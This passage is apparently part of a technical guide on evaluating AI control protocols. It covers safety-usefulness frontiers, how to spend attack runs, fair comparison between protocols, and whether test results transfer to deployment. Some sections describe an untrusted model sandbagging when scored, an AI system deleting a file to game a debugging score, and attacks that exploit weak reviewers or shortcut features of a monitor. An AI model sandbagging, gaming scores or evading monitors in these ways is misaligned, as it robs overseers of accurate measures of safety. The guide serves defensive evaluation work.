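A quick search can eliminate poor settings with few runs. Apart from noise, a weak search can only make a setting look too safe, so evaluators can drop a setting that already looks clearly less safe than a thoroughly tested one and is also less useful. A setting that looks good after a quick search still needs a thorough one. Suppose the evaluators have 10 settings and 6,000 attack runs. An equal split gives each setting 600 runs, perhaps 360 for searching and 240 for the final measurement. If they instead use 100 runs on each setting and can drop half of them,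 the remaining five get 600 runs each for searching and 400 for measurement. At a failure rate of 20%, the standard error falls from 2.6 percentage points to 2.0, and each remaining setting gets two thirds more search runs.

After that, the remaining runs should go to settings whose place on the frontier is in doubt. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn, 2025) re-measures a point only while the estimated probability that it dominates some member of the frontier is between a lower and an upper limit. Control evaluators could apply a similar rule to the chance that a setting belongs on the frontier, with limits of, say, 10% and 90%. After 100 runs each, C has about a 20% chance of coming out safer than B, so both should get more runs. After 500 runs each, the chance is about 5%, so the evaluators can stop.

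In their simulations, the value of re-measuring depended on the shape of the noise. It mattered most when an unlucky draw could make a bad point look very good, and never re-measuring often did best when noise could make a point look only slightly better than it was. Measured per task, a setting with a true safety of 0.99 can look at most 0.01 too safe, while one at 0.70 can easily look 0.05 too safe after 100 runs. If the operator cares about safety per task, repeat measurements are therefore more useful for the settings in the middle of the chart. If the operator cares about a deployment of 1,000 tasks, the safest settings need the most runs, because a failure is almost certain at a per-task safety of 0.99 and impossible at 1.00.

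## Comparing two frontiers on equal terms

One protocol is clearly better than another if its frontier is above the other's at every level of usefulness and the evaluators measured both frontiers in the same way. Six differences in measurement can create or hide such a lead.

| What differs | Which frontier tends to look better |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The one whose tasks offer fewer openings for attack, or are so easy that few need the untrusted model |
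| Model pair | Often the one whose untrusted model is worse at attacking |
| Attack effort | The one that faced the weaker search |
| Unit of safety | The one that counts failures per task instead of per deployment |
| Interpolation | The one that joins its points with straight lines instead of steps |
| Range of settings | The one with more settings tested |

Some of these effects are large. In the earlier search example, the best attack succeeded on 12% of tasks after 10 hours and 28% after 80, so the same setting could have a safety of 0.88 in a study that searched for 10 hours and 0.72 in one that searched for 80. A setting with a safety of 0.98 per task has a safety of 0.82 over ten independent tasks, which is worse than a setting with 0.90 over ten tasks. In the first worked example, the straight line between A and B is up to 0.20 higher than the step.

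The effect of the model pair is the hardest to predict, because normalised usefulness and attack strength each depend on both models. A better trusted model may catch more attacks, but it also leaves a smaller usefulness gap between the two models for the protocol to recover.

Attack effort is hard to equalise. Giving each red team 40 hours can favour the more complicated protocol, because its red team spends more of that time working out how the protocol works. A fairer rule is to search for attacks on each protocol until new attempts stop improving on old ones, then adapt each team's best attacks to the other protocol.

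An unequal comparison can still be informative if readers know which protocol each mismatch favors. For example, if the protocol that looks safer also faced the longer search, equal searches would probably have widened its lead. Readers also need an interval for the difference between the frontiers, because overlapping bands don't show whether the frontiers differ.

### The study of fairness methods

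Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether unequal comparisons had misled researchers in fair classification, which aims for classifiers that make errors at similar rates across demographic groups. Cruz and Hardt measured unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. If a classifier correctly accepts 80% of the qualified people in one group and 70% in another, the gap is at least 0.10. The frontier plots accuracy against this gap.

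A 2016 paper co-authored by Hardt proposed a simple method called postprocessing, which leaves a trained model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold on the model's scores. Hundreds of later papers claimed to do better by adjusting the training data or the training itself. Cruz and Hardt identify two errors in the comparisons behind such claims.

The first error was to use different base models. A new method could look better at achieving fairness only because it started from a more accurate model. The second was to hold the methods to different levels of strictness. Researchers usually ran postprocessing until the error rates were exactly equal, because a simple algorithm existed for that case. The newer methods left some gap and so kept more accuracy. Exact equality can reduce accuracy considerably, since it may require randomising some predictions for all but one group.

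Cruz and Hardt corrected the second error by writing a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap, which turns postprocessing from one point into a curve. They corrected the first by introducing unprocessing, which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gap. The result shows how accurate the model's underlying scores are.

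Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 82% with a gap of 0.30, and a fairness-trained model has an accuracy of 79% with a gap of 0.05, so neither dominates the other. Unprocessing the second model raises its accuracy to 81% and its gap to 0.28, so its scores are slightly worse than the first model's. If postprocessing the first model to a gap of 0.05 leaves it with 80% accuracy, it beats the fairness-trained model's 79% at the same gap.

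The experiment covered four standard kinds of model, alone and combined with five fairness methods, for a total of 20 combinations. Cruz and Hardt trained 50 versions of each with randomly chosen training options, which gave 1,000 models per scenario. They used five datasets from a US census survey, once with four racial groups and once with two, and one dataset from a medical survey. That made 11 scenarios, six datasets and 11,000 models. For each scenario, they followed the same steps:

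1. Train the 1,000 models.
2. Unprocess every model on validation data and pick the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. Postprocess that model for a series of permitted gaps, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

In every scenario, the curve from that one model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals. The result is more convincing because the comparison favored the other methods in two ways. Each had 50 versions, so some probably did well on the test data by luck, while Cruz and Hardt chose the postprocessed model before seeing the test data. One of the other methods also took about ten times as long to train as the basic model.

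The finding does not rule out a benefit from fairness methods. On three of the five census datasets with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing was one trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt's explanation is that the method had found more accurate scores, which simple thresholds could then adjust for fairness. "Matched" also includes differences too small to detect, and the confidence intervals were wide on the medical dataset, the smallest of the six.

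Some of the tests could hardly have distinguished between the methods. With only two groups, the most accurate model had a gap below 0.01 on two of the census datasets, so there was almost no unfairness to remove. Cruz and Hardt advise against using those datasets with two groups to compare fairness methods. The equivalent in control is a set of tasks on which hardly any attack succeeds, so every protocol looks excellent.

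In theory, the result should hold when a model's scores are close to the best possible, as measured by squared error, because postprocessing them is then close to optimal too. Other researchers have constructed cases where postprocessing is not optimal, but none appeared among the 11,000 models. All the data was tabular, and standard methods probably get close to the best possible scores on such data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they call for more work on when the result fails in practice.

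Evidence from other fields supports the broader lesson about baselines. Cruz and Hardt cite studies of information retrieval, recommender systems and image generation in which apparent progress shrank or vanished when new methods were compared with a well-run older one. In the privacy-defence study a year later, a tuned standard method also outperformed newer defences.

### Protocols tested on different models

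When two control protocols are tested on different model pairs, a difference in their results may come from the models rather than the protocols. Suppose one team reports a safety of 0.80 for protocol 1 with an older pair, and another reports 0.88 for protocol 2 with a newer pair. Both settings get a raw score of 64% on the same honest tasks. Running each protocol on the other's pair at the same raw score would provide the two missing results, so the protocols could be compared on the same models.

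| Safety at a raw score of 64% | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Protocol 2 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Protocol 1 is slightly safer than protocol 2 with either pair of models, so protocol 2's published lead came entirely from the models it was tested with. The raw score is the better measure for this comparison because the two pairs have different baselines.

Control evaluators have no quick equivalent of unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt only had to choose new thresholds for scores they already had, which usually took seconds. Changing the model pair changes both the honest work and the attacks, so it requires new runs and a new search. A team that lacks the resources to build a second frontier can still run one or two settings of the rival protocol on its own model pair, at the level of usefulness that matters most.

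Unequal strictness is easier to fix. If evaluators plot a new protocol at several thresholds but the older one only at its strictest, they should loosen the older one until it is as useful as the new one and then compare their safety.

Cruz and Hardt also found that the model with the more accurate scores stayed ahead at every level of fairness they compared. Evaluators can't assume the same of control protocols, because the strongest attack can change with the threshold. A lead at one threshold is therefore poor evidence of a lead at another, and comparing protocols at a single threshold isn't enough.

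### Summarising a frontier in one number

When two frontiers cross, neither dominates, and people often reach for a single score. The most common is the hypervolume, which with two axes is the area that the measured points dominate. Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, define it as the volume covered by all the boxes that stretch from a fixed reference point to each measured point. For two points in order of usefulness and a reference point (r_u, r_s), it is

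H = (u₁ − r_u)(s₁ − r_s) + (u₂ − u₁)(s₂ − r_s)

Any term with a negative height counts as zero. For example, suppose an invented frontier F has points (0.3, 0.95) and (0.6, 0.85), and another, G, has points (0.5, 0.90) and (0.9, 0.60). With the reference point at (0, 0), F scores 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.54, and G scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.69.

| Reference safety | F | G | Higher score |
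|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.69 | G |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | tie |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.05 | F |

G wins when the reference safety is below 0.5, and F wins when it is from 0.5 to 0.95. An evaluator who picks the reference point after seeing the results can therefore pick the winner. A reference safety of 0 gives credit for safety levels no operator would accept. A better choice is the lowest safety the intended operators would tolerate, and it should be fixed before the evaluation.

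A set of points that dominates another has the higher hypervolume, as long as the improvement is above the reference point. Friedrich and colleagues say hypervolume is the only common indicator with this property. A set can also have the higher hypervolume without dominating the other, as G does against F when the reference safety is 0.

Testing more settings also raises the score, even when the underlying curve is the same. Suppose safety falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as usefulness rises from 0 to 1. Four evenly spaced settings on this line have a hypervolume of 0.40, and nine have 0.45.

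The area under the normalised curve is the average safety as usefulness goes from 0 to 1:

area = ∫ s(u) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

The area under the frontier needs no reference point because the two baselines fix the ends, but it depends on how the evaluators join the points. The frontier in the first worked example has an area of 0.72 with steps and 0.81 with straight lines. Random mixing of the two baselines has an area of 0.70, which also relies on a straight line, so the right comparison is with 0.81. Comparing it with 0.72 would wrongly suggest that the protocol adds almost nothing.

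Including the baselines also changes the result for F and G. Suppose both protocols use the same model pair and untrusted-only has a safety of 0.40. An operator who needs more usefulness than F's settings offer can use the untrusted model alone. With a reference point of (0, 0), adding the untrusted-only point raises F's area to 0.70 and G's to 0.73. If we include both baselines and connect the points with straight lines, the areas are 0.81 and 0.83. Most of G's original lead of 0.15 arose because F's designers stopped testing at a usefulness of 0.60.

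An average over all levels of usefulness still includes levels that don't matter to an operator. If the work requires a usefulness of at least 0.60, the average should start at 0.60.

Friedrich and colleagues prefer a measure without a reference point. Their approximation ratio is the smallest factor by which both coordinates of a set's points must be multiplied for the set to cover every point on the true frontier. The same calculation can compare two measured frontiers. G's points must grow by a factor of 1.2 to cover F's, and F's must grow by 1.5 to cover G's, which favours G. But ratios work poorly for safety, because going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises safety by a factor of only 1.01 while cutting failures tenfold.

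### Choosing by costs

An operator who knows what failures cost doesn't need to score the whole frontier. Provost and Fawcett draw iso-performance lines on the ROC chart, each of which joins points with the same expected cost. The slope of these lines is

(cost of a false alarm × share of honest cases) / (cost of a miss × share of harmful cases)

In one of their examples, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by five to one. If both errors are equally bad, the slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and a different classifier is best.

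The same idea works on a safety–usefulness chart. Going from B (0.80, 0.70) to A (0.40, 0.90) gains 0.20 of safety and loses 0.40 of usefulness, so A is better when a unit of safety is worth more than two units of usefulness. To put that in money, let h be the probability that the model is hostile, g the value of recovering the whole gap between the baselines on one task, and L the loss from a successful attack. If a hostile model's other work is worth nothing extra, the expected value per task is

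(1 − h) g u − h L (1 − s)

A unit of safety is then worth hL, and a unit of usefulness is worth (1 − h)g. The last column below assumes a 1% chance of hostility and a gap worth $10 per task.

| Units of usefulness that a unit of safety is worth | Best setting | Loss per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | Trusted-only | More than $3,960 |
| 2 to 4 | A | $1,980 to $3,960 |
| 0.67 to 2 | B | $660 to $1,980 |
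| Less than 0.67 | Untrusted-only | Less than $660 |

The weak part of this calculation is h, which the evaluation doesn't measure. If h could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, the loss at which A overtakes B ranges from $180 to about $20,000. When costs are uncertain, Provost and Fawcett advise working out the range of possible slopes and keeping the part of the convex hull that this range selects. That may narrow the choice to two or three settings.

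For F and G, the better protocol changes three times as safety becomes more valuable. G is better when a unit of safety is worth less than 1.2 units of usefulness, F from 1.2 to 2, G again from 2 to 4, and F above 4. Provost and Fawcett write that one classifier is better than another only if it dominates over the entire chart, and otherwise they recommend keeping both. An operator who can run both protocols can also keep both, because all four points are on the frontier of the combined set, but this requires building and maintaining two systems.

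### Floors and ranks

Many operators can't quantify the harm from the worst failures and prefer to set a minimum level of safety. Provost and Fawcett describe the same approach for classifiers, called the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which fixes the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and then picks the classifier with the highest true-positive rate. The best protocol again depends on the limit. With a safety floor of 0.80, F is better because it reaches a usefulness of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for G. With a floor of 0.90, G is better because its usefulness stays at 0.50 while F's falls to 0.30.

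A floor doesn't require an estimate of h, and very valuable work can't override it, as it can in the cost calculation, so a floor is the better starting point for severe harms. But it leaves the tradeoff between safety and usefulness implicit. An operator who sets the floor at 0.90 and so runs A instead of B is acting as if a unit of safety were worth at least two units of usefulness. It is worth calculating this ratio and asking whether the operator agrees with it.

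Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025), in *COPA*, propose a method for choosing among many options when the axes have different units. It replaces each score with a rank, the share of options that do better on that axis. It then multiplies each rank r by a weight ω and combines them:

[(ω_u r_u)^p + (ω_s r_s)^p]^(1/p)

The option with the lowest result wins. With p = 1 and equal weights, this is equivalent to choosing the option with the lowest average rank. As p grows, the worse of the two weighted ranks counts for more, until only that rank matters.

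Ranks prevent the axis with the bigger numbers from dominating. Javaloy and colleagues applied COPA, which uses ranks, to 2,148 language models with scores for performance and carbon emissions. With both weighted equally, adding the raw numbers selected a model in the top 1% for performance but worse than 86% of the models on emissions. COPA selected one in the top 18% on both. They also re-ranked 14 methods for training a model on several tasks at once. One method came third by the usual average of relative improvements but last by every version of COPA. One task had distorted the average because its reference error was close to zero, much as a narrow gap between baselines distorts normalised usefulness.

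Ranks discard too much information for a safety–usefulness frontier, though. On a frontier, the most useful setting is the least safe, the second most useful is the second least safe, and so on. With equal weights and a high p, COPA therefore picks a setting in the middle of the list, whether the next setting loses 0.01 of safety or 0.30.

The choice also depends on settings that nobody would run. With equal weights and a high p, the choice among the five settings in the first worked example is B. Adding two settings at (0.20, 0.80) and (0.30, 0.75), both of which A dominates, worsens B's safety rank and changes the choice to A, even though A and B are unchanged.

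Javaloy and colleagues acknowledge that ranks ignore the size of differences and tell users to check the original scores. They also show how to combine COPA with fixed limits, for example by choosing only among classifiers whose unfairness is at most 0.02 while still computing ranks over all the classifiers. COPA seems best used this way in control, by applying the safety floor first and then using ranks to choose among the remaining settings by usefulness, cost and delay.

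### A better frontier or a move along the same one

The size of a shift is the new version's safety minus the old frontier's safety at the same usefulness. Suppose a new version of a protocol raises safety from 0.70 to 0.82 but lowers usefulness from 0.80 to 0.60. The old version ran at B. Mixing A and B at random already gave a safety of 0.80 at a usefulness of 0.60, so 0.10 of the gain came from moving along the old frontier and only 0.02 from a better one. With 400 attack runs, the standard error of the new safety figure is about 0.02, so even the 0.02 improvement could be due to chance.

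On one census dataset, Cruz and Hardt found that ordinary models and fairness-trained models formed nearly separate groups on the chart. After unprocessing, the fairness-trained models overlapped with the ordinary ones, and postprocessing moved the ordinary models to where the fairness-trained ones had been. The two kinds of training had produced similar scores with different cut-offs, which placed the models at different points along one curve.

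Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, looked for a shift in AI agents' trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and found mostly movement along a line. The agents attempted 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as changing a patient's medication when the request doesn't give the new dose. An automatic evaluator scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most requests were legitimate, safety meant avoiding careless harm, and both scores came from the same runs, so the results don't form a control frontier, but the same question about shifts applies to control frontiers.

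Plaut trained four small open models on examples of better and worse behaviour. The training runs rewarded safety alone, helpfulness alone, one after the other, or both at once. Across all runs, the changes in safety and helpfulness from each starting model fell close to a downward line that accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). The order of training affected where a model ended up. When helpfulness training came second, models kept an average of 84% of the earlier safety gain. Training on both at once produced another point on the same line.

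The line doesn't prove that agents must trade safety for helpfulness. With one of the evaluators, GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, both higher than the 2.25 and 1.39 scored by Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four starting models. An agent can also earn full marks on both by looking up the missing information before it acts. Plaut's training data included attempts by GPT-5.1, but the trained models didn't learn to be both safe and helpful. Plaut leaves open whether the cause was the training method, too little data or something more fundamental. The runs that rewarded both goals had far fewer training examples, and the study covers only one benchmark and one training method.

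The R² doesn't show whether the frontier moved, because it measures only how closely the changes follow a line. If training had improved every model on both axes while also spreading them out, the changes could follow a line just as closely, but the line would pass above the point of no change. Measuring changes from each model's own start also removes any difference between their starting points, so four models on four parallel lines would appear to be on the same line. To find a shift, evaluators have to plot the original scores and check whether the new points are above the old frontier.

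## Checking that the test stands for the deployment

An operator who relies on an operating point assumes that its safety and usefulness scores would hold in real use, which researchers call external validity. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that validity belongs to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself. They examined the common practice of using a single benchmark (a standard test) to represent an AI agent's general safety. The same 18 models from 2024 and 2025 ranked in different orders on three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B came first for not completing harmful tasks and last for recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. Neither result is wrong, because the benchmarks measure different things, but a developer who chose a model based on one benchmark might not expect a poor result on another.

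A point on a control frontier applies to a deployment only if the test correctly represents five things: the mix of tasks, what counts as a failure, how much damage each failure does, how people behave, and whether the trusted model is safe.

### The mix of tasks

In this invented example, the untrusted model leads the trusted one by 30 points on both kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Share of test | Share of deployment | Points recovered, out of 30 | Attack 1 succeeds | Attack 2 succeeds |
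|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 80% | 40% | 27 | 5% | 1% |
| Server administration | 20% | 60% | 12 | 40% | 50% |

On the test's mix of tasks, the setting recovers 24 of 30 points and the strongest attack, attack 1, succeeds on 12% of tasks, so the evaluators publish a usefulness of 0.80 and a safety of 0.88. On the deployment's mix, usefulness is 0.60. Reweighting the results for attack 1 gives a safety of 0.74, but attack 2 is stronger on this mix and succeeds on 30% of tasks, so safety is 0.70. Reweighting the published attack therefore gives only an upper bound on safety. Evaluators can help by publishing every attack's results for each kind of task, but an operator with a very different mix needs to search for the strongest attack again.

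Reweighting also can't supply conditions that the test left out. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, point out that some evaluators cut off internet access for safety, although real attackers usually have it. They also describe a model that printed a command and its correct output without running the command, because the puzzle was in its training data. If the honest tasks in a control evaluation have leaked into training data, P and U will both be higher than the models could achieve on new work.

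### What counts as a failure

Most scorers record an attack as either a success or a failure. Gekker and colleagues object that a model that gets 90% of a process right and fails at the last step scores the same as one that achieves nothing. In a control evaluation, an attack that regularly completes nine steps out of ten may be one small improvement away from success, so evaluators should report how far the attacks got.

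An attack run can also end harmlessly for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. Suppose the untrusted model refuses to attack on 40% of tasks, and its attacks succeed on 30% of the rest. Counting the refusals as safe gives a failure rate of 18%. But the safety axis assumes a model willing to attack, which might succeed on 30% of all tasks. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with unusable outputs on one benchmark, so they calculated the score twice, counting every such output first as safe and then as a successful attack. Here that would give a range of 18% to 58%, which is too wide to be very useful, so the red team should reduce refusals before anyone publishes a figure.

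The definition of success matters for usefulness too. Gekker and colleagues cite an AI system whose debugging score depended on its output matching the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, printed nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

### Failures that count alike

Under the safety metric, each successful attack counts as one failure, whether it wastes an hour of computing or deletes the backups. Suppose a nuisance attack succeeds on 20% of tasks and costs $1,000 each time, while a destructive one succeeds on 2% and costs $100,000. A red team that looks for the highest success rate will choose the nuisance attack, and the evaluators will report a safety of 0.80. But the expected loss per task is $200 for the nuisance attack and $2,000 for the destructive one. To avoid overlooking the more damaging attack, evaluators can sort failures into a few classes of damage and search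 for the strongest attack in each class.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity, of which 14 gave a principled reason for their levels. Pass/fail rates were the main or only measure in 79% of the benchmarks, and 81% tested only for risks that the designers had defined in advance. Yu and colleagues searched conference papers and preprints by keyword, filtered the results by hand, and classified the benchmarks in batches. New patterns stopped appearing after about 160, and they continued to 210 to make sure. The sample includes benchmarks for bias and privacy, so these percentages don't describe control evaluations, where a red team at least searches for new attacks. The criticism of pass/fail rates still applies to control evaluations, because their safety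 axis is a pass/fail rate.

They advise calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, because it is measured only on the benchmark's own prompts and "probability" suggests that it holds elsewhere. They recommend combining it with data on how often each kind of request occurs in practice. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 83% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 85% of those involving violence or extremism. In a large collection of real conversations, these categories made up 5.9% and 0.8% of queries. Multiplying each share by the rate of non-refusal gives 1.03% and 0.12% of all queries, so similar refusal rates imply exposures that differ by a factor of more than eight. Control evaluators can weight results by how often each kind of task occurs, but not by how often the model attacks.

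Yu and colleagues also show how to put severity into money. They estimate the yearly copyright liability of a platform with 1,000 daily users by multiplying rough figures:

- 1 in 100 attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeeds
- 1 in 100 queries is such an attempt
- 1 in 1,000 infringements leads to legal action
- users send about 3 million queries a year
- a typical court award is about $32,000

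The result is about $10,000 a year, which they offer only as an order of magnitude. It probably understates the expected loss, because the typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, and awards ranged from hundreds of dollars to millions. If awards follow a log-normal distribution, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, and the liability is about $130,000 a year. Severity-weighted safety would have the same weakness, because its average would depend mostly on rare, very large losses, and few attack runs would contain one.

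Yu and colleagues suggest covering the uncertainty that intervals miss with a safety margin, as engineers do. Evaluators treat the measured failure rate as a lower bound and multiply it by a chosen factor. A factor of 5 turns 0.2% into 1%, but it would turn 30% into an impossible 150%, so the method only suits low rates. The factor is a judgement, so evaluators should publish the measured rate next to the adjusted one.

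### Reviewers and the trusted model

Some protocols depend on people, for example to check flagged outputs. Suppose a protocol flags 80% of attacks and the reviewers in the test recognise 95% of those, so 76% of attacks fail. In deployment, the reviewers have two minutes per alert instead of fifteen, and almost every alert is a false alarm. If they recognise only 60% of the flagged attacks, safety falls from 0.76 to 0.48 although the software hasn't changed. Staff may also bypass a slow protocol for urgent tasks, and a model that can recognise those tasks will attack during them.

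Such numbers are usually guesses. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, says that important gaps remain in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, partly because the pace of development makes it hard to test them under realistic conditions. An operator could get some evidence by occasionally slipping staged attacks into the reviewers' normal queue and counting how many they catch.

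Evaluators should separately test the assumption that the trusted model is safe. They can repeat the attack runs with the trusted model approving everything it checks. If B's safety falls from 0.70 to 0.45, those checks contributed 0.25 of it. A hostile trusted model could do more damage by helping with the attack, so a stricter test lets the red team control both models. Evaluators should also name the trusted model's version and explain why they trust it, since a newer version may be less trustworthy.

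### Two numbers from two sets of runs

A single deployment may not show both of an operating point's numbers, because usefulness describes an honest model and safety describes a hostile one. If an operator runs B, at (0.80, 0.70), for 10,000 tasks, gets the expected usefulness and sees no failures, that supports the usefulness figure of 0.80 but isn't evidence that safety is higher than 0.70. Checking the safety figure takes more staged attacks.

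The honest runs also rely on the untrusted model doing its best. If it holds back when evaluators score its work, the raw score falls and the protocol looks less useful than it could be. The effect on normalised usefulness depends on where the model holds back, as this table shows for the earlier example with T = 40%.

| Where the model holds back | P | U | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64% | 70% | 0.80 |
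| Only under the protocol | 55% | 70% | 0.50 |
| By 9 points in both arrangements | 55% | 61% | 0.71 |
| By half its lead over the trusted model in both | 52% | 55% | 0.80 |

In the last row, u is unchanged although the setting completes 12 points less work, so the problem could be seen only in the raw scores. An operator disappointed by the measured usefulness might loosen the safeguards to recover work that the model was withholding. A model could also work well in the test and badly in use, and this would not show up on either axis unless the evaluators count deliberately poor work as a failure.

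### Scores that reflect features of the test

A test can also be easier than the deployment because its attacks and its honest work differ in some superficial way. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, audited data used to test guards, which are programs that approve or block an AI agent's actions. They asked three questions:

1. Can a simple feature predict which examples carry the label "unsafe"?
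2. Does the guard block examples with that feature more often?
3. Does the guard's decision change when only that feature changes?

A yes to one question is a reason to ask the next, but it doesn't mean the next answer is also yes. For example, a feature can predict the labels even if no guard uses it.

Simple rules did very well at the first level. In a public sample of agents' work on live software, attacks tended to have shorter commands than honest work, and average command length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.91. In a second dataset, a rule that looked up the usual label for each tool had an F1 of 0.90, which dropped to 0.50 on areas of work the rule had not seen. F1 combines the share of blocked actions that are harmful with the share of harmful actions that are blocked.

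In a third dataset, blocking everything gave an F1 of 0.84. Wang and colleagues found the same flaw in another benchmark, where always answering "unsafe" scored 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Labeling every example harmful gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of examples that are harmful, so the score is high whenever harmful examples are common. A safety–usefulness frontier is less vulnerable to this flaw, because a protocol that blocks all the untrusted model's work has little or no usefulness.

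For the second and third levels, Demirkiran and Ernstberger looked at a tag that encloses text from outside sources. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard, blocked 74% of harmless steps that contained the tag and 0.4% of those that didn't. They then edited 64 steps and ran each version three times. Rewording the tag lowered the blocking rate by 8.3 percentage points, and replacing tool names with meaningless ones raised it by 11.5 points. Changing only the layout, as a control, lowered it by 1.6 points. Haiku still blocked every harmful step, so the edits affected only false alarms. But its measured accuracy rose from 73% to 82% with the new tag and fell to 62% with the new tool names.

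The same edits barely affected GPT-5.6 Luna, with changes of 0.0 and 1.0 points, so the sensitivity depends on the guard. The 64 steps were not a random sample, and nobody did a blind check that the edits preserved the meaning. The new tag also marked the text more clearly as untrusted, and a guard might reasonably respond to that difference.

On a control frontier, false alarms like Haiku's would mainly affect usefulness. The command lengths are more worrying for safety. If the attacks in a test are shorter than the honest work, a protocol may catch them because they are short and miss longer attacks in deployment. A red team that adapts its attacks to the protocol has a good chance of finding this weakness, but a fixed collection of old attacks would not reveal it.

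### What disclosure lets an outsider check

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without them shows what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed, and testing with them shows how well they work. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be very dangerous in the hands of someone who gets around the refusals. Developers may also find that a model refuses none of these requests but currently knows too little to do harm, in which case they need better safeguards before they build a more capable one.

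They illustrated this with four models of the time and 39 dangerous chemistry requests. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, scoring 70–75% on a related multiple-choice test, but GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the requests and o1 with 10–15%. If a company sets the highest acceptable score on the knowledge test at 60%, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, while a limit of 80% might allow all four models. A company could choose the limit that suits its product. This is a good reason to follow Gekker and colleagues' advice to agree on limits while designing the evaluation.

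Bowen and colleagues wrote about misuse and say that their proposal doesn't address misaligned models. A control frontier has a close equivalent, though, because the untrusted-only point gives the failure rate without safeguards. If that rate is 60% and B's is 30%, B stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the rate without safeguards is only 32%, B stops almost none, and its safety of 0.70 mostly reflects the model's or the red team's lack of skill at attacking. An outsider who sees only B's figure can't distinguish these cases.

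When Bowen and colleagues surveyed companies in early 2025, most reported only one of the two tests. OpenAI had published both for o1, Anthropic only the first for its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and Google only the second for Gemini 1.5. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests, so the results may have understated the models' abilities. Outsiders can spot this problem if companies publish the number of refusals. If details of an attack would help real attackers, Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies give the details to a government body that can check them and publish a summary.

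### A reporting list

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects guidance on reporting evaluations, including recommendations to choose metrics before designing tasks, to run different evaluations on the same model versions, and to state when an evaluation becomes obsolete. The list below applies these and the earlier points to a published frontier.

| What to report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Raw scores for the setting and both baselines | A usefulness of 0.80 means the setting completes 80% of tasks |
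| Results for each kind of task | The point holds for any mix of work |
| Definition of failure, with counts of refusals and partial successes | Every attack that didn't count as a success was stopped by the safeguards |
| Failure rates by class of damage | Equal safety means equal losses |
| Unit of safety and stopping rule | 0.99 per task means 0.99 per deployment |
| Attack effort and what the red team knew | No stronger attack exists |
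| Untrusted-only failure rate | The protocol produced all of the safety |
| Reviewers' workload and how many attacks they caught | Busy staff will do as well as the reviewers in the test |
| Trusted model's version, reasons for trusting it, and results if its checks fail | Somebody measured the trusted-only safety of 1.00 |
| Settings and model versions in both sets of runs | An operator can get any plotted pair |
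| Intervals, number of settings tried, and how the chart joins the points | The curve is exact, and every point on it is available |
| Date, and the changes that would require a new test | The result covers the next model |

Suppose a company reports that its protocol for software maintenance has a usefulness of 0.85 (P = 67%, T = 50%, U = 70%) and a safety of 0.97 per task (18 successful attacks in 600 runs). The report covers everything on the list except the untrusted-only failure rate, the classes of damage and the reviewers' workload, so a potential buyer asks for all three.

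The company replies that the same attack succeeds 30 times in 600 runs without safeguards. The protocol therefore stops 12 of 30 attacks, or 40%, though a reader of the original report might have thought it stopped 97%. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 15 slowed a program down and 3 exposed customer data. The serious failures occurred in only 0.5% of runs, but the red team was trying to maximize the overall success rate, and attacks designed to expose data might do so more often.

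In the test, reviewers had fifteen minutes for each alert and caught all 12 of the attacks that the protocol stopped. The buyer's staff would have two minutes. If they caught only 6, 24 of 600 attacks would succeed. The buyer would then be giving up 3 points of raw score and its staff's time to lower the attack success rate from 5% to 4%.
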